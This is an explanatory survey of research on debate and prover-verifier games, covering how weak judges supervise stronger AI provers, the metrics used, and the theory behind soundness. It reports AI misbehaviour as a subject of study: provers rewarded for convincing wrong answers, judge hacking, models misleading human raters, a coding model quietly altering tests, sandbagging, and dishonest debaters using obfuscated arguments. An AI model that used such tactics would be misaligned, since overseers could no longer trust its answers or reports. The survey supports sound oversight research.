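# Whether training AI provers to be more capable lowers human judge accuracy in debate and verification games

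## Provers, judges and the question

Debate and verification games are methods for supervising an AI model whose work is hard to check. A strong model, called the prover, gives an answer and an argument for it. A weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, decides whether to accept the answer. Developers can use that decision as the reward when they train the prover, so the judge's mistakes affect what the prover learns. Researchers want to know whether training the prover to be more capable makes the judge wrong more often, and how much of the prover's extra ability developers can obtain with only a weaker judge as a guide.

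Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, studied a small instance of the problem. They gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution to a school mathematics problem was right. Contractors could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet, and had to guess if time ran out. In one sample task, a pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad each weigh 50 pounds, which is 10 pounds less than a yellow snake and 20 pounds more than a red bird. The contractor has to judge a solution for the total weight of all five animals in a 20-pound container. The model's answer, 260 pounds, is right, but the solution includes the statement that the frog is a toad and spreads the final addition over a long chain of equals signs.

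Wrong solutions can look just as orderly. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work for general readers, includes two from a model that was rewarded for convincing wrong answers. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. One solution is correct until the last line, where it multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. The other makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, but its arithmetic is then correct and gives 75. A judge who checks only the arithmetic will catch the first error and miss the second.

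### Roles and protocols

The words "prover" and "verifier" come from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a limited one that a statement is true. In work on language models, a verifier is a judge model trained to score whether solutions are correct. Kirchner and colleagues used small verifiers as judges during training and people afterwards.

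Consultancy, the simplest protocol, has one prover and no opponent. One model argues for an answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to ordinary use of a chatbot, where one person reviews one model's answer. Experimenters often assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a worst case, and also tests open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. The distinction matters when comparing protocols, because a consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is an easy baseline to beat.

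Debate adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Neither side has to lie, because both may give the same answer.

Many recent experiments use an asymmetric form of debate, in which the prover offers a solution and a second model, the critic, examines it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, call the prover Alice and the critic Bob. They sample the judge model eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes favour Alice's solution, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25, so Bob earns more when more votes go against the solution, even if the solution is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges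 Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the prover, which makes it more of a second checker than an advocate. Researchers test whether these methods help by comparing the judge's accuracy with the same judge's accuracy when it reads no arguments.

### How a verdict becomes a lesson

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several candidate solutions to a problem, an outside signal scores them, and an update to the model's internal numbers makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle often repeats for thousands of steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, distinguishes symbolic scorers, such as an exact answer checker, a compiler or a proof checker, from learned ones, which are models that estimate quality. Ground-truth reinforcement learning scores solutions against known correct answers. In reinforcement learning from human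 feedback, people rate outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the main model is trained on the reward model's scores. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that this involves three separate quantities: whether the output is correct, whether a hurried person approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Training directly raises predicted approval, and improves correctness only as far as the three agree.

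If a judge accepts a wrong solution because it sounds confident, training reinforces it, and confident wrong solutions become more common. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a bad answer does more damage than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors. The judge can also be human. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases among the things an advanced system may learn to exploit.

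Much of what people want from AI has no reliable answer key to train on, so research on scalable oversight looks for ways a weaker supervisor can give accurate training signals to a stronger system. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on the 2026 experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of code, which should be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests. They add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too many for a person to read quickly. They therefore expect developers to use current models to judge the training of the next ones.

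Besides wrong answers, they worry that a coding model that earns reward by quietly altering the tests might pick up a general habit of ignoring what its users intended. The critic in their scheme is meant to prevent such rewards. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate.

Most experiments nevertheless use mathematics, code or reading comprehension, where answer keys exist. The researchers keep the key out of the training reward, or at least hide it from the judge, and use it to count the judge's mistakes.

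### Four ways to make a prover more capable

"More capable" can refer to several changes, and they may affect a judge differently. The simplest is an increase in model size. In one pairing from Elasky and colleagues' coding experiments, the larger Qwen model solved 73.7% of the problems by itself, and the smaller one that judged it solved 65.2%. The gap was far wider in OpenAI's work, where the provers had roughly a thousand times the pretraining compute of their verifiers. A larger model may write subtler mistakes or clearer explanations, but size alone does not steer it towards any particular judge's weaknesses.

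When a prover is trained for correct answers, a checker compares its final line with the key and gives no credit for clarity. The reward is the same whether the steps stay readable or decay into repetition and private shorthand. Any loss of judge accuracy is a side effect, which Kirchner and colleagues set out to measure with their 45-second test.

The effect of training a prover to win the judge's approval depends on whether the judge can check the work. If so, the surest way to win approval is to be right, and the reward works much like an answer key. Otherwise, an answer can persuade the judge without being correct, and the training favours persuasion. Wen and colleagues found the second pattern with human evaluators, whose approval rose after training while the correctness of the answers barely changed.

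The fourth method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged. The researcher draws n outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This approximates training against the judge with fewer resources, because it also selects for whatever the judge likes. The selection can be strong. If a model writes a wrong but highly convincing solution once in fifty attempts, a batch of 100 will contain at least one about 87% of the time. However, best-of-n sampling can only pick from what the model already writes occasionally, whereas training can move step by step towards outputs that were almost impossible at the start.

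That limit raises the question of capability elicitation, or getting a model to show an ability it already has. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) explains that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on ability, since a model may perform below its best. Researchers study an extreme case by building "password-locked" models, which answer well only when the prompt contains a trigger string. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes further training on a few correct demonstrations as a strong way to recover the hidden ability.

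Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing abilities or creates new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a practical test, in which the original and trained models each get the same large number of attempts at every problem. If the trained model solves problems that the original doesn't, training has expanded its range. Otherwise, training has only made existing solutions more frequent.

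Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give evidence for the first view in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Ground-truth training raised a small model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of it alone. The 4% figure understates the change, because each substituted token affects all the text after it, and the solutions were nearly twice as long. By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can combine simple steps into chains of reasoning that the original model lacked.

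The dispute matters for how much a weak judge can achieve. A judge cannot teach mathematics it does not know, but it may be able to tell which of the prover's attempts is better, and that could be enough to draw out an ability the prover has but does not yet show. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues relies on a gap of this kind. Their prover starts slightly below the judge at solving the problems and overtakes it after a little training.

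### Two expectations

In 2018, Irving and colleagues set out both a hope and a fear about debate. The hope rests on their central claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge learns all this without having to search for it, because each side has a reason to bring up what the other left out.

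On this view, stronger players help the judge. They find better objections, and one sound objection is enough to refute an argument. If the same model plays both sides, the opponent improves along with the prover. The judge's task can stay simple even when the subject is complex, much as a novice who could not choose a good move in Go can still count the score after experts play. A prover that understands a problem better may also explain it better. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments offer some support, since stronger debaters led to modestly higher judge accuracy.

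The fear that more capable provers will mislead judges rests on the judges' limits. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a true objection may not persuade them. A dispute over a proof thousands of pages long may narrow to a single inference, but that inference can involve concepts the judge doesn't know. A judge might also follow every step of a long debate but lose track of the overall argument. Irving and colleagues conceded that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds much like training it to deceive. They added that debate needs opponents of similar strength, since a prover that far outclasses its opponent may tell lies the opponent cannot refute. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a prover optimised hard enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

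Both expectations can be true of the same model. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work by Saunders and others, who found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise and are also better critics. In consultancy, only the first change affects the judge. In debate, the outcome depends on whether critics improve faster than answers become harder to criticise, and on whether the judge can use a good criticism. Irving and colleagues argued from complexity theory that above some threshold of judging ability, the strength of the debaters is the only practical limit on what debate can settle. They left open whether people are above that threshold. The answer may also depend on judging conditions. With a calculator and ten minutes, almost anyone could check the frog problem line by line, but in 45 seconds a judge may have little to go on except how the solution reads.

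## How judge accuracy and recovered capability are measured

Suppose a judge reads 100 solutions from an untrained prover, 50 of them correct and 50 incorrect. The judge accepts 45 of the correct solutions and 10 of the incorrect ones. The verdicts fall into four groups:

- True positives (TP), correct solutions that the judge accepts: 45
- False negatives (FN), correct solutions that the judge rejects: 5
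- False positives (FP), incorrect solutions that the judge accepts: 10
- True negatives (TN), incorrect solutions that the judge rejects: 40

Judge accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, in this case 85%:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Accuracy does not show which way the judge errs, so researchers also report two error rates, here 20% and 10%:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

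false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

After the prover is trained, the judge reads another 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, and accepts 48 of the correct ones and 25 of the incorrect ones. Accuracy drops to 73%. Training makes the prover's solutions more convincing whether or not they are right, so the false negative rate falls to 4% but the false positive rate rises to 50%.

The two error rates correspond loosely to completeness and soundness. In Kirchner and colleagues' formal definition, completeness requires the honest prover to be correct, and the verifier to accept its solution, on every problem. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution that any prover from the same model family could write. No neural network meets that standard, so they look for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions from the honest prover and few incorrect ones from provers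 trained for a limited time to fool it. Rejecting those incorrect solutions is harder than rejecting ordinary mistakes, which are not written to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

### Why researchers balance their samples

A prover's natural output is rarely split evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. If the trained prover solves 90% of its problems, and the judge is right about 96% of the correct solutions and 50% of the incorrect ones, the judge's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 91.4%. The judge appears to have improved from the original 85%, although it now misses half of all errors and would score 90% by accepting every solution unread.

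The easier mix of solutions accounts for only part of the apparent improvement. With its original error rates, the judge would have scored 89% on the same output. Becoming more credulous raises its accuracy by another 2.4 points, because nine in ten solutions are right, so accepting one is usually correct.

Balanced samples remove this effect. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of small models supervising larger ones, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) balanced their language test sets so that guessing would score 50%. Kirchner and colleagues collected at most one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each prover and gave every contractor a balanced set from each stage of training.

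During training the mix changes from step to step, so researchers often use summary scores that depend on it less than accuracy does. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1. An F1 score combines two shares for one class of solutions: how many of the solutions that the judge puts in the class belong there, and how many of those that belong there the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the scores for the two classes:

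F1 (correct) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 (incorrect) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1 (correct) + F1 (incorrect)) / 2

They chose it because consultancy tends to make a judge agree with the prover, and a judge that defaults to one verdict can score well on plain accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments, use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts track the truth:

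MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. MCC uses all four counts, so it falls both when a prover tricks the judge into accepting errors and when a critic tricks it into rejecting correct work. The scores for the example are as follows.

| Measure | Before training, balanced sample | After training, balanced sample | After training, natural output (90% correct) |
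|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 73% | 91.4% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

MCC still depends somewhat on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. If the judge had kept its original error rates while the prover went from 50% to 90% correct, MCC would still have fallen from 0.70 to 0.56. This could be a problem for Kenton and colleagues, who define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC over training, but their prover only went from about two thirds correct to about three quarters at its peak. Over that range, the example judge's MCC would fall by only about 0.02, so a large fall in their data would need another explanation.

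### Win rate

Debater win rate is the number of debates a model wins divided by the number it plays. For a prover with no opponent, it is the share of solutions that the judge accepts. In the balanced samples above, this share rises from 55% to 73% as judge accuracy falls. A rising win rate shows that a prover has become more persuasive, but an answer key is needed to tell whether it is also right more often. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) therefore reports the two separately, and measures skill through debates between versions of the model saved at different points in training.

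Comparing saved versions also solves a problem with self-play, in which one model plays both sides. If both sides improve at the same pace, the win rate stays flat and training appears to have stalled. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by matching each version of the prover with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. For about the first 40% of training, later provers did better against the same critic.

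Some studies summarise many such matches as Elo ratings, borrowed from chess. A player rated *d* points above its opponent should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Like win rate, an Elo rating measures success with a judge and doesn't directly measure whether the player's claims are true.

### Performance gap recovered

None of these measures shows how much of a strong model's ability a developer obtains by training the model under a weak judge. Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered to measure this. They trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained one copy of a large model on the small model's labels and another copy on the correct labels. The small model's score is the floor, and the score of the large model trained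 on correct labels is the ceiling, which stands for the large model's full ability on the task.

performance gap recovered = (protocol − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the model trained under weak supervision scores 70%, it has recovered half the gap, for a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means weak supervision worked as well as an answer key. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. Large models usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. These models learned from labels alone, without debate.

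The legibility tax describes the other side of the same gap:

legibility tax = accuracy of a prover trained only for correctness − accuracy of a prover trained to stay checkable

If the provers score 80% and 70%, the tax is 10 percentage points. Kirchner and colleagues found such a tax in school mathematics, but they think their measurement may overstate it because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. A second model that rewrote the working as a clear explanation might preserve more of the accuracy.

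Performance gap recovered becomes unstable when the floor and the ceiling are close. Suppose the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 62%. A protocol that scores 61% recovers half the gap, but a one-point error in its score would change the result to 0% or 100%. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 1.5 points. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the Burns experiments with open models on 25 datasets, excluded four on which the floor, student and ceiling scores were all almost perfect. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovers 45% of a 4.7-point gap, so a one-point error in debate's score would change that figure to 24% or 67%.

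Studies also choose different floors. Kenton and colleagues use the score of a prover trained under the same judge without a critic, so the 45% of the gap they report as recovered measures what the critic adds. Burns and colleagues would have used the judge's own score on the problems, 66.7%. With that floor, debate recovers 76% of the gap, and training without a critic recovers 56%.

A stronger prover can lower the share of capability recovered even if judge accuracy stays the same. If the floor and the protocol stay at 60% and 70% while the ceiling rises from 80% to 90%, the share recovered drops from a half to a third. In the Burns experiments, larger models with the same supervisor recovered a greater share on language tasks and a smaller share on chess puzzles. Such trends are hard to interpret without the raw scores.

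Results also depend on when in training they are measured. When the gap between the models was wide, the larger one often improved at first and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's errors. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy against the answer key peaked raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Kenton and colleagues also compare peak scores, which they found using the key. Because a developer without a key could not find the peak, Kenton and colleagues give more weight to how long each method stays near it.

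### Design choices that change the result

Kirchner and colleagues' 45-second limit leaves a judge little chance to solve the problem alone. They also recorded how long contractors took to reach a correct verdict, because longer times can show that solutions have become harder to read even when accuracy has not fallen. Experimenters restrict model judges in similar ways. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, making it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, scored each exchange from the probabilities its judge assigned to a single token.

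In many debate experiments the judge lacks information. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one where the expert has read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. Debaters can support their answers with certified quotations, and a judge who guesses is right half the time. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can see the passage. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping it check an argument.

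With mathematics or code, the judge usually sees everything it needs but is less able than the prover. Making the prover more capable widens this gap, since a better mathematician may use steps the judge cannot follow. It does not widen a gap in information in the same way, because stronger and weaker debaters have read the same story hidden from the judge, and a genuine quotation can still settle the question. Good results with hidden text are therefore weak evidence about judges who can see the whole problem but cannot solve it.

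Assigning sides affects the measures as well as the arguments. If experimenters make a consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, the balance of right and wrong answers stays the same however capable the consultant becomes. When provers choose their own answers, more capable ones are right more often, and that alone can raise the judge's raw accuracy. But assigned sides also make the model defend answers it would never have given, and the judge's error rate on those may differ from its error rate on the prover's own mistakes.

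To balance their sample, Kirchner and colleagues drew 128 solutions to each problem and excluded the problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, which were about a third of the total. Human accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not solve reliably, so leaving out the ones it always solved probably makes the average decline look steeper than it would be across all problems. They also excluded four of their 75 contractors, whose verdicts were statistically no better than chance.

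The order of the tasks can also matter. In an earlier pilot, contractors saw solutions in order of training round over a month, and the researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. For the main study, they randomised the assignment and limited each person to four hours.

A task is saturated when models already score close to the maximum, which leaves little for training to improve and few errors for the judge to catch. Arcadia Alignment began with problems that its prover solved less than 60% of the time, then repeated the analysis on randomly chosen problems that the prover solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found most of them either saturated or unreliably labelled.

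Those two faults make each other worse. If a prover is right on 97% of problems and the answer key is wrong on 3%, about half the answers the key marks as incorrect will be right. A judge who accepts those answers will appear to have made false positives.

Studies also differ in what the judge must assess. Kirchner and colleagues told contractors to judge the solution and not just its final answer, whereas the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments ruled only on the final answer. Judging only the answer can be hard because a flawed argument may still end in the right number, so a judge that finds a mistake may have to solve the problem itself.

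### Accurate verdicts and accurate provers

Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs the judge's verdict to be accurate. A developer who uses the judge only during training, and then releases the prover alone, needs the prover to be accurate after training. Much of the earlier work on debate measured judge accuracy, while Arcadia Alignment and Kenton and colleagues treat the trained prover's accuracy as the goal.

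Suppose that an untrained prover gives 50 wrong answers in every 100, and the judge accepts 10 of them. After training, the prover gives only 10 wrong answers in every 100, and the judge accepts 5. Half as many errors get through, but the judge now catches only 50% of the wrong answers, down from 80%. That may be worthwhile for routine work, but not if the judge is there to catch rare and serious errors.

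The two goals can also diverge because training can depend more on the judge scoring correct attempts above incorrect ones than on its final verdicts being right. Suppose a harsh critic persuades the judge to give correct solutions 40% of its votes and incorrect ones 20%. The judge then rejects every solution by majority vote, so its accuracy on a balanced sample is 50%. Correct solutions still earn twice the reward of incorrect ones, so the prover can keep improving.

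A prover can outperform the judge that trains it if it does not copy the judge's errors. In the Burns experiments, larger models agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller models did, although training rewarded agreement with the supervisor.

Accurate verdicts do not guarantee a good training signal. A flaw in the judge barely affects its accuracy if the prover rarely triggers it, but judge hacking can make the prover trigger it often. Arcadia Alignment saw a similar effect without any training. When it selected the coding solutions that the judge scored highest, the prover's win rate rose and the share of correct solutions fell.

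## What the theory predicts about stronger provers

A stronger prover can mislead a judge more often only if the judge makes mistakes that the prover can find. Complexity theorists have designed checking procedures that rarely accept a false claim from any prover, however powerful. Researchers have sought similar guarantees for judges that are people or neural networks, but each attempt relies on assumptions that real judges and models only partly meet.

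### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power, then accepts or rejects its claim. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, set out two requirements:

- Completeness: some honest prover can always convince the verifier of the correct answer, whatever the input.
- Soundness: for every input and every prover, the verifier accepts an incorrect answer with probability at most *s*, the soundness error.

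Soundness covers provers that know the verifier's code and any prover that training could produce, so a more capable prover cannot raise the chance of a false positive above *s*.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, gives a simple example. Suppose a prover claims that the answer for 212 and 159 is 53, and offers the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can exceed 53. A prover trying to pass off 1 as the answer would need multiples of 212 and 159 that add up to 1, but none exist because every such sum is a multiple of 53.

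Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. Without proofs, the model was right 99.8% of the time. After training on transcripts of successful proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved its answer only 60.3% of the time. Adding intermediate steps to the transcripts raised the share of answers it proved to 96.7%, while 98.6% of its answers were right.

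If the verifier accepts only correct answers, it errs only by rejecting correct answers that the model failed to prove. These false negatives fell from about 38.5% of all answers when the proofs were poor to about 1.9% when they were better, so the verifier's accuracy rose from about 61.5% to 98.1%.

With a sound verifier, a model's win rate also gives a lower bound on its accuracy, even without an answer key. If the verifier accepts a share *β* of the model's answers, at least a share *β* − *s* of all its answers must be correct.

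Many interactive proofs use random checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of Freivalds' check for the product of two large matrices *A* and *B*. The prover states a product *C*. The verifier then picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If *C* is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so five independent checks accept a wrong product at most once in 32 attempts. Extra capability doesn't help the prover, because it has to commit to *C* before it sees *r*. A judge that is only accurate on average doesn't provide this protection, since a prover can search for the rare false solutions that the judge accepts.

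Sound verifiers exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially many steps. These verifiers run in polynomial time, which means that their number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. However, the task needs an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this result is false for computations that consult a black box, such as a person's opinion of a clause in a contract. They use competition between two provers to get around the problem.

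### Verifiers that learn from a game

For most tasks, nobody knows how to write a sound verifier by hand. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training one against a prover. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

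The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Game theorists call the stable outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses a strategy expecting the follower to make its best response. A verifier that leads has to expect the prover to find the most convincing message the checking rule allows, so its best choice is a rule that no prover can fool, if one is available. Anil and colleagues proved that, in this version of the game, reaching equilibrium is equivalent to finding a complete and sound protocol.

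If the prover leads, the verifier adapts to whatever messages the prover sends. An informative message would help the verifier recognise the cases where the answer is "no", so the prover does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". If the two play simultaneously, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover, since neither player can establish a protocol alone. The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the question. Otherwise, in the theoretical model, it can pick the rule that outputs the right answer and never learn to check anything.

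The researchers tested the idea on small images that each contained a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue but could look at only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also optimised messages directly, without the prover. The verifier rejected all the false claims from the strengthened prover and nearly all those backed by optimised messages. When the image had no blue plus, the prover could only point to the most convincing patch, and the verifier could see that the patch did not contain one. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

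This is evidence that a learned verifier can withstand a stronger prover, but the task suits the method unusually well, because the verifier can settle the question by looking at the right spot. Anil and colleagues also note that their search may have missed false proofs.

Kirchner and colleagues extended the theory to written solutions. In their game, a helpful prover *h* aims for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover *s* aims for incorrect ones that it accepts. The verifier *v* gives each solution a score from 0 to 1 and suffers a loss when the score differs from the truth. The prover's reward is *r*(*v*, *q*), where *q* is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and 0 otherwise. The reward must satisfy two conditions:

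*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all scores *v*₁ and *v*₂

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂

A solution that suits the prover's role therefore always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, more convincing ones get higher rewards. By Theorem 1, if provers can be any fixed function from problems to solutions, a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium (*v*\*, *h*\*, *s*\*) is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

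To prove one direction, suppose that *v*\* and *h*\* are complete and sound. The helpful prover is already correct and gets the top score on every problem, so it cannot improve. The sneaky prover scores 0 for every incorrect solution and would score less by switching to a correct one. The verifier makes no errors, so it cannot improve either. Therefore, no player can gain by changing strategy.

For the other direction, take any equilibrium in which the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier rejected one of its correct solutions, the loss would not be zero. If any incorrect solution had a score above 0, the sneaky prover would earn more by using it. Each case contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium with zero loss, so completeness and soundness must hold.

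The step that sets the verifier's loss to zero matters most for a weak judge. It requires that a perfect verifier be available, which Anil and colleagues explicitly assume. A small network may be unable to represent such a verifier. The game could then settle into an equilibrium in which the verifier makes as few errors as it can but still accepts some false solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues list further gaps between the theorem and practice. Language models produce random outputs and can represent only some of the possible functions, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They therefore look for an approximate equilibrium by training the verifier and the provers in turn. Their definition of soundness also covers only one model family, so a verifier that meets it may still fail against provers from a more capable family, which can write solutions that the original provers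 could not.

### What a second prover adds

Debate gives the judge an opponent's help in finding errors. To estimate how much this could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and assumed that the debaters play perfectly. For a question *q*, the class of problems that the judge can settle grows with the number of turns:

| Speakers | The answer is "yes" if | Problems the judge can settle |
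|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) accepts | P |
| Alice | some statement *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) accept | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accept for every reply *y* | Σ₂P |
| Both, for polynomially many turns | Alice has a winning strategy | PSPACE |

One example of a PSPACE problem is counting the primes in a huge range of numbers. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of all numbers up to 100 bits long contains about 10³⁰ numbers, but the debate needs only about 100 rounds.

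With perfect debaters and an error-free judge, the honest side wins. This result does not show how accuracy changes as imperfect debaters improve, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. It also assumes that Bob can count the primes in each half, which would take enormous computing power. A debater with realistic limits may know that a claim is false without knowing where the mistake is.

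That gap leads to the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice splits her claim into a thousand smaller ones, each stating that no factor lies in a particular range. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but to identify it he would have to find a factor, which is far harder than testing for primality. If he guesses, he will usually choose a true subclaim and lose the debate.

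Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an easy strategy for a dishonest debater that leaves an honest opponent with an intractable problem, and reports that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. An opponent of equal ability is therefore not always enough to keep a prover honest.

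### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the prover write out its full argument in steps that a person could check. Its opponent can point to a faulty step, so the judge needs to examine only a small part of the argument, and the number of human judgments stays constant as the argument gets longer. For a long contract, the judges would read a fixed number of sentences regardless of its length. The honest side needs only polynomial computing time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

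This goes further than the original theory because the honest side can win even when it is much weaker. However, the protocol applies only to problems whose solutions people could check given enough time, and the model must be able to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that for a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The models must also predict how people would judge each step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the work, shows that natural attempts to shorten the arguments by bringing back recursion run into obfuscation again.

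Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps the recursion. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks an estimate she considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob could give each of the thousand subclaims a probability of 99.9%, which is consistent with one of them being false, so he no longer has to find the factor. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so on average she cannot show that his estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. An honest estimator can therefore win on average against a dishonest prover of similar strength.

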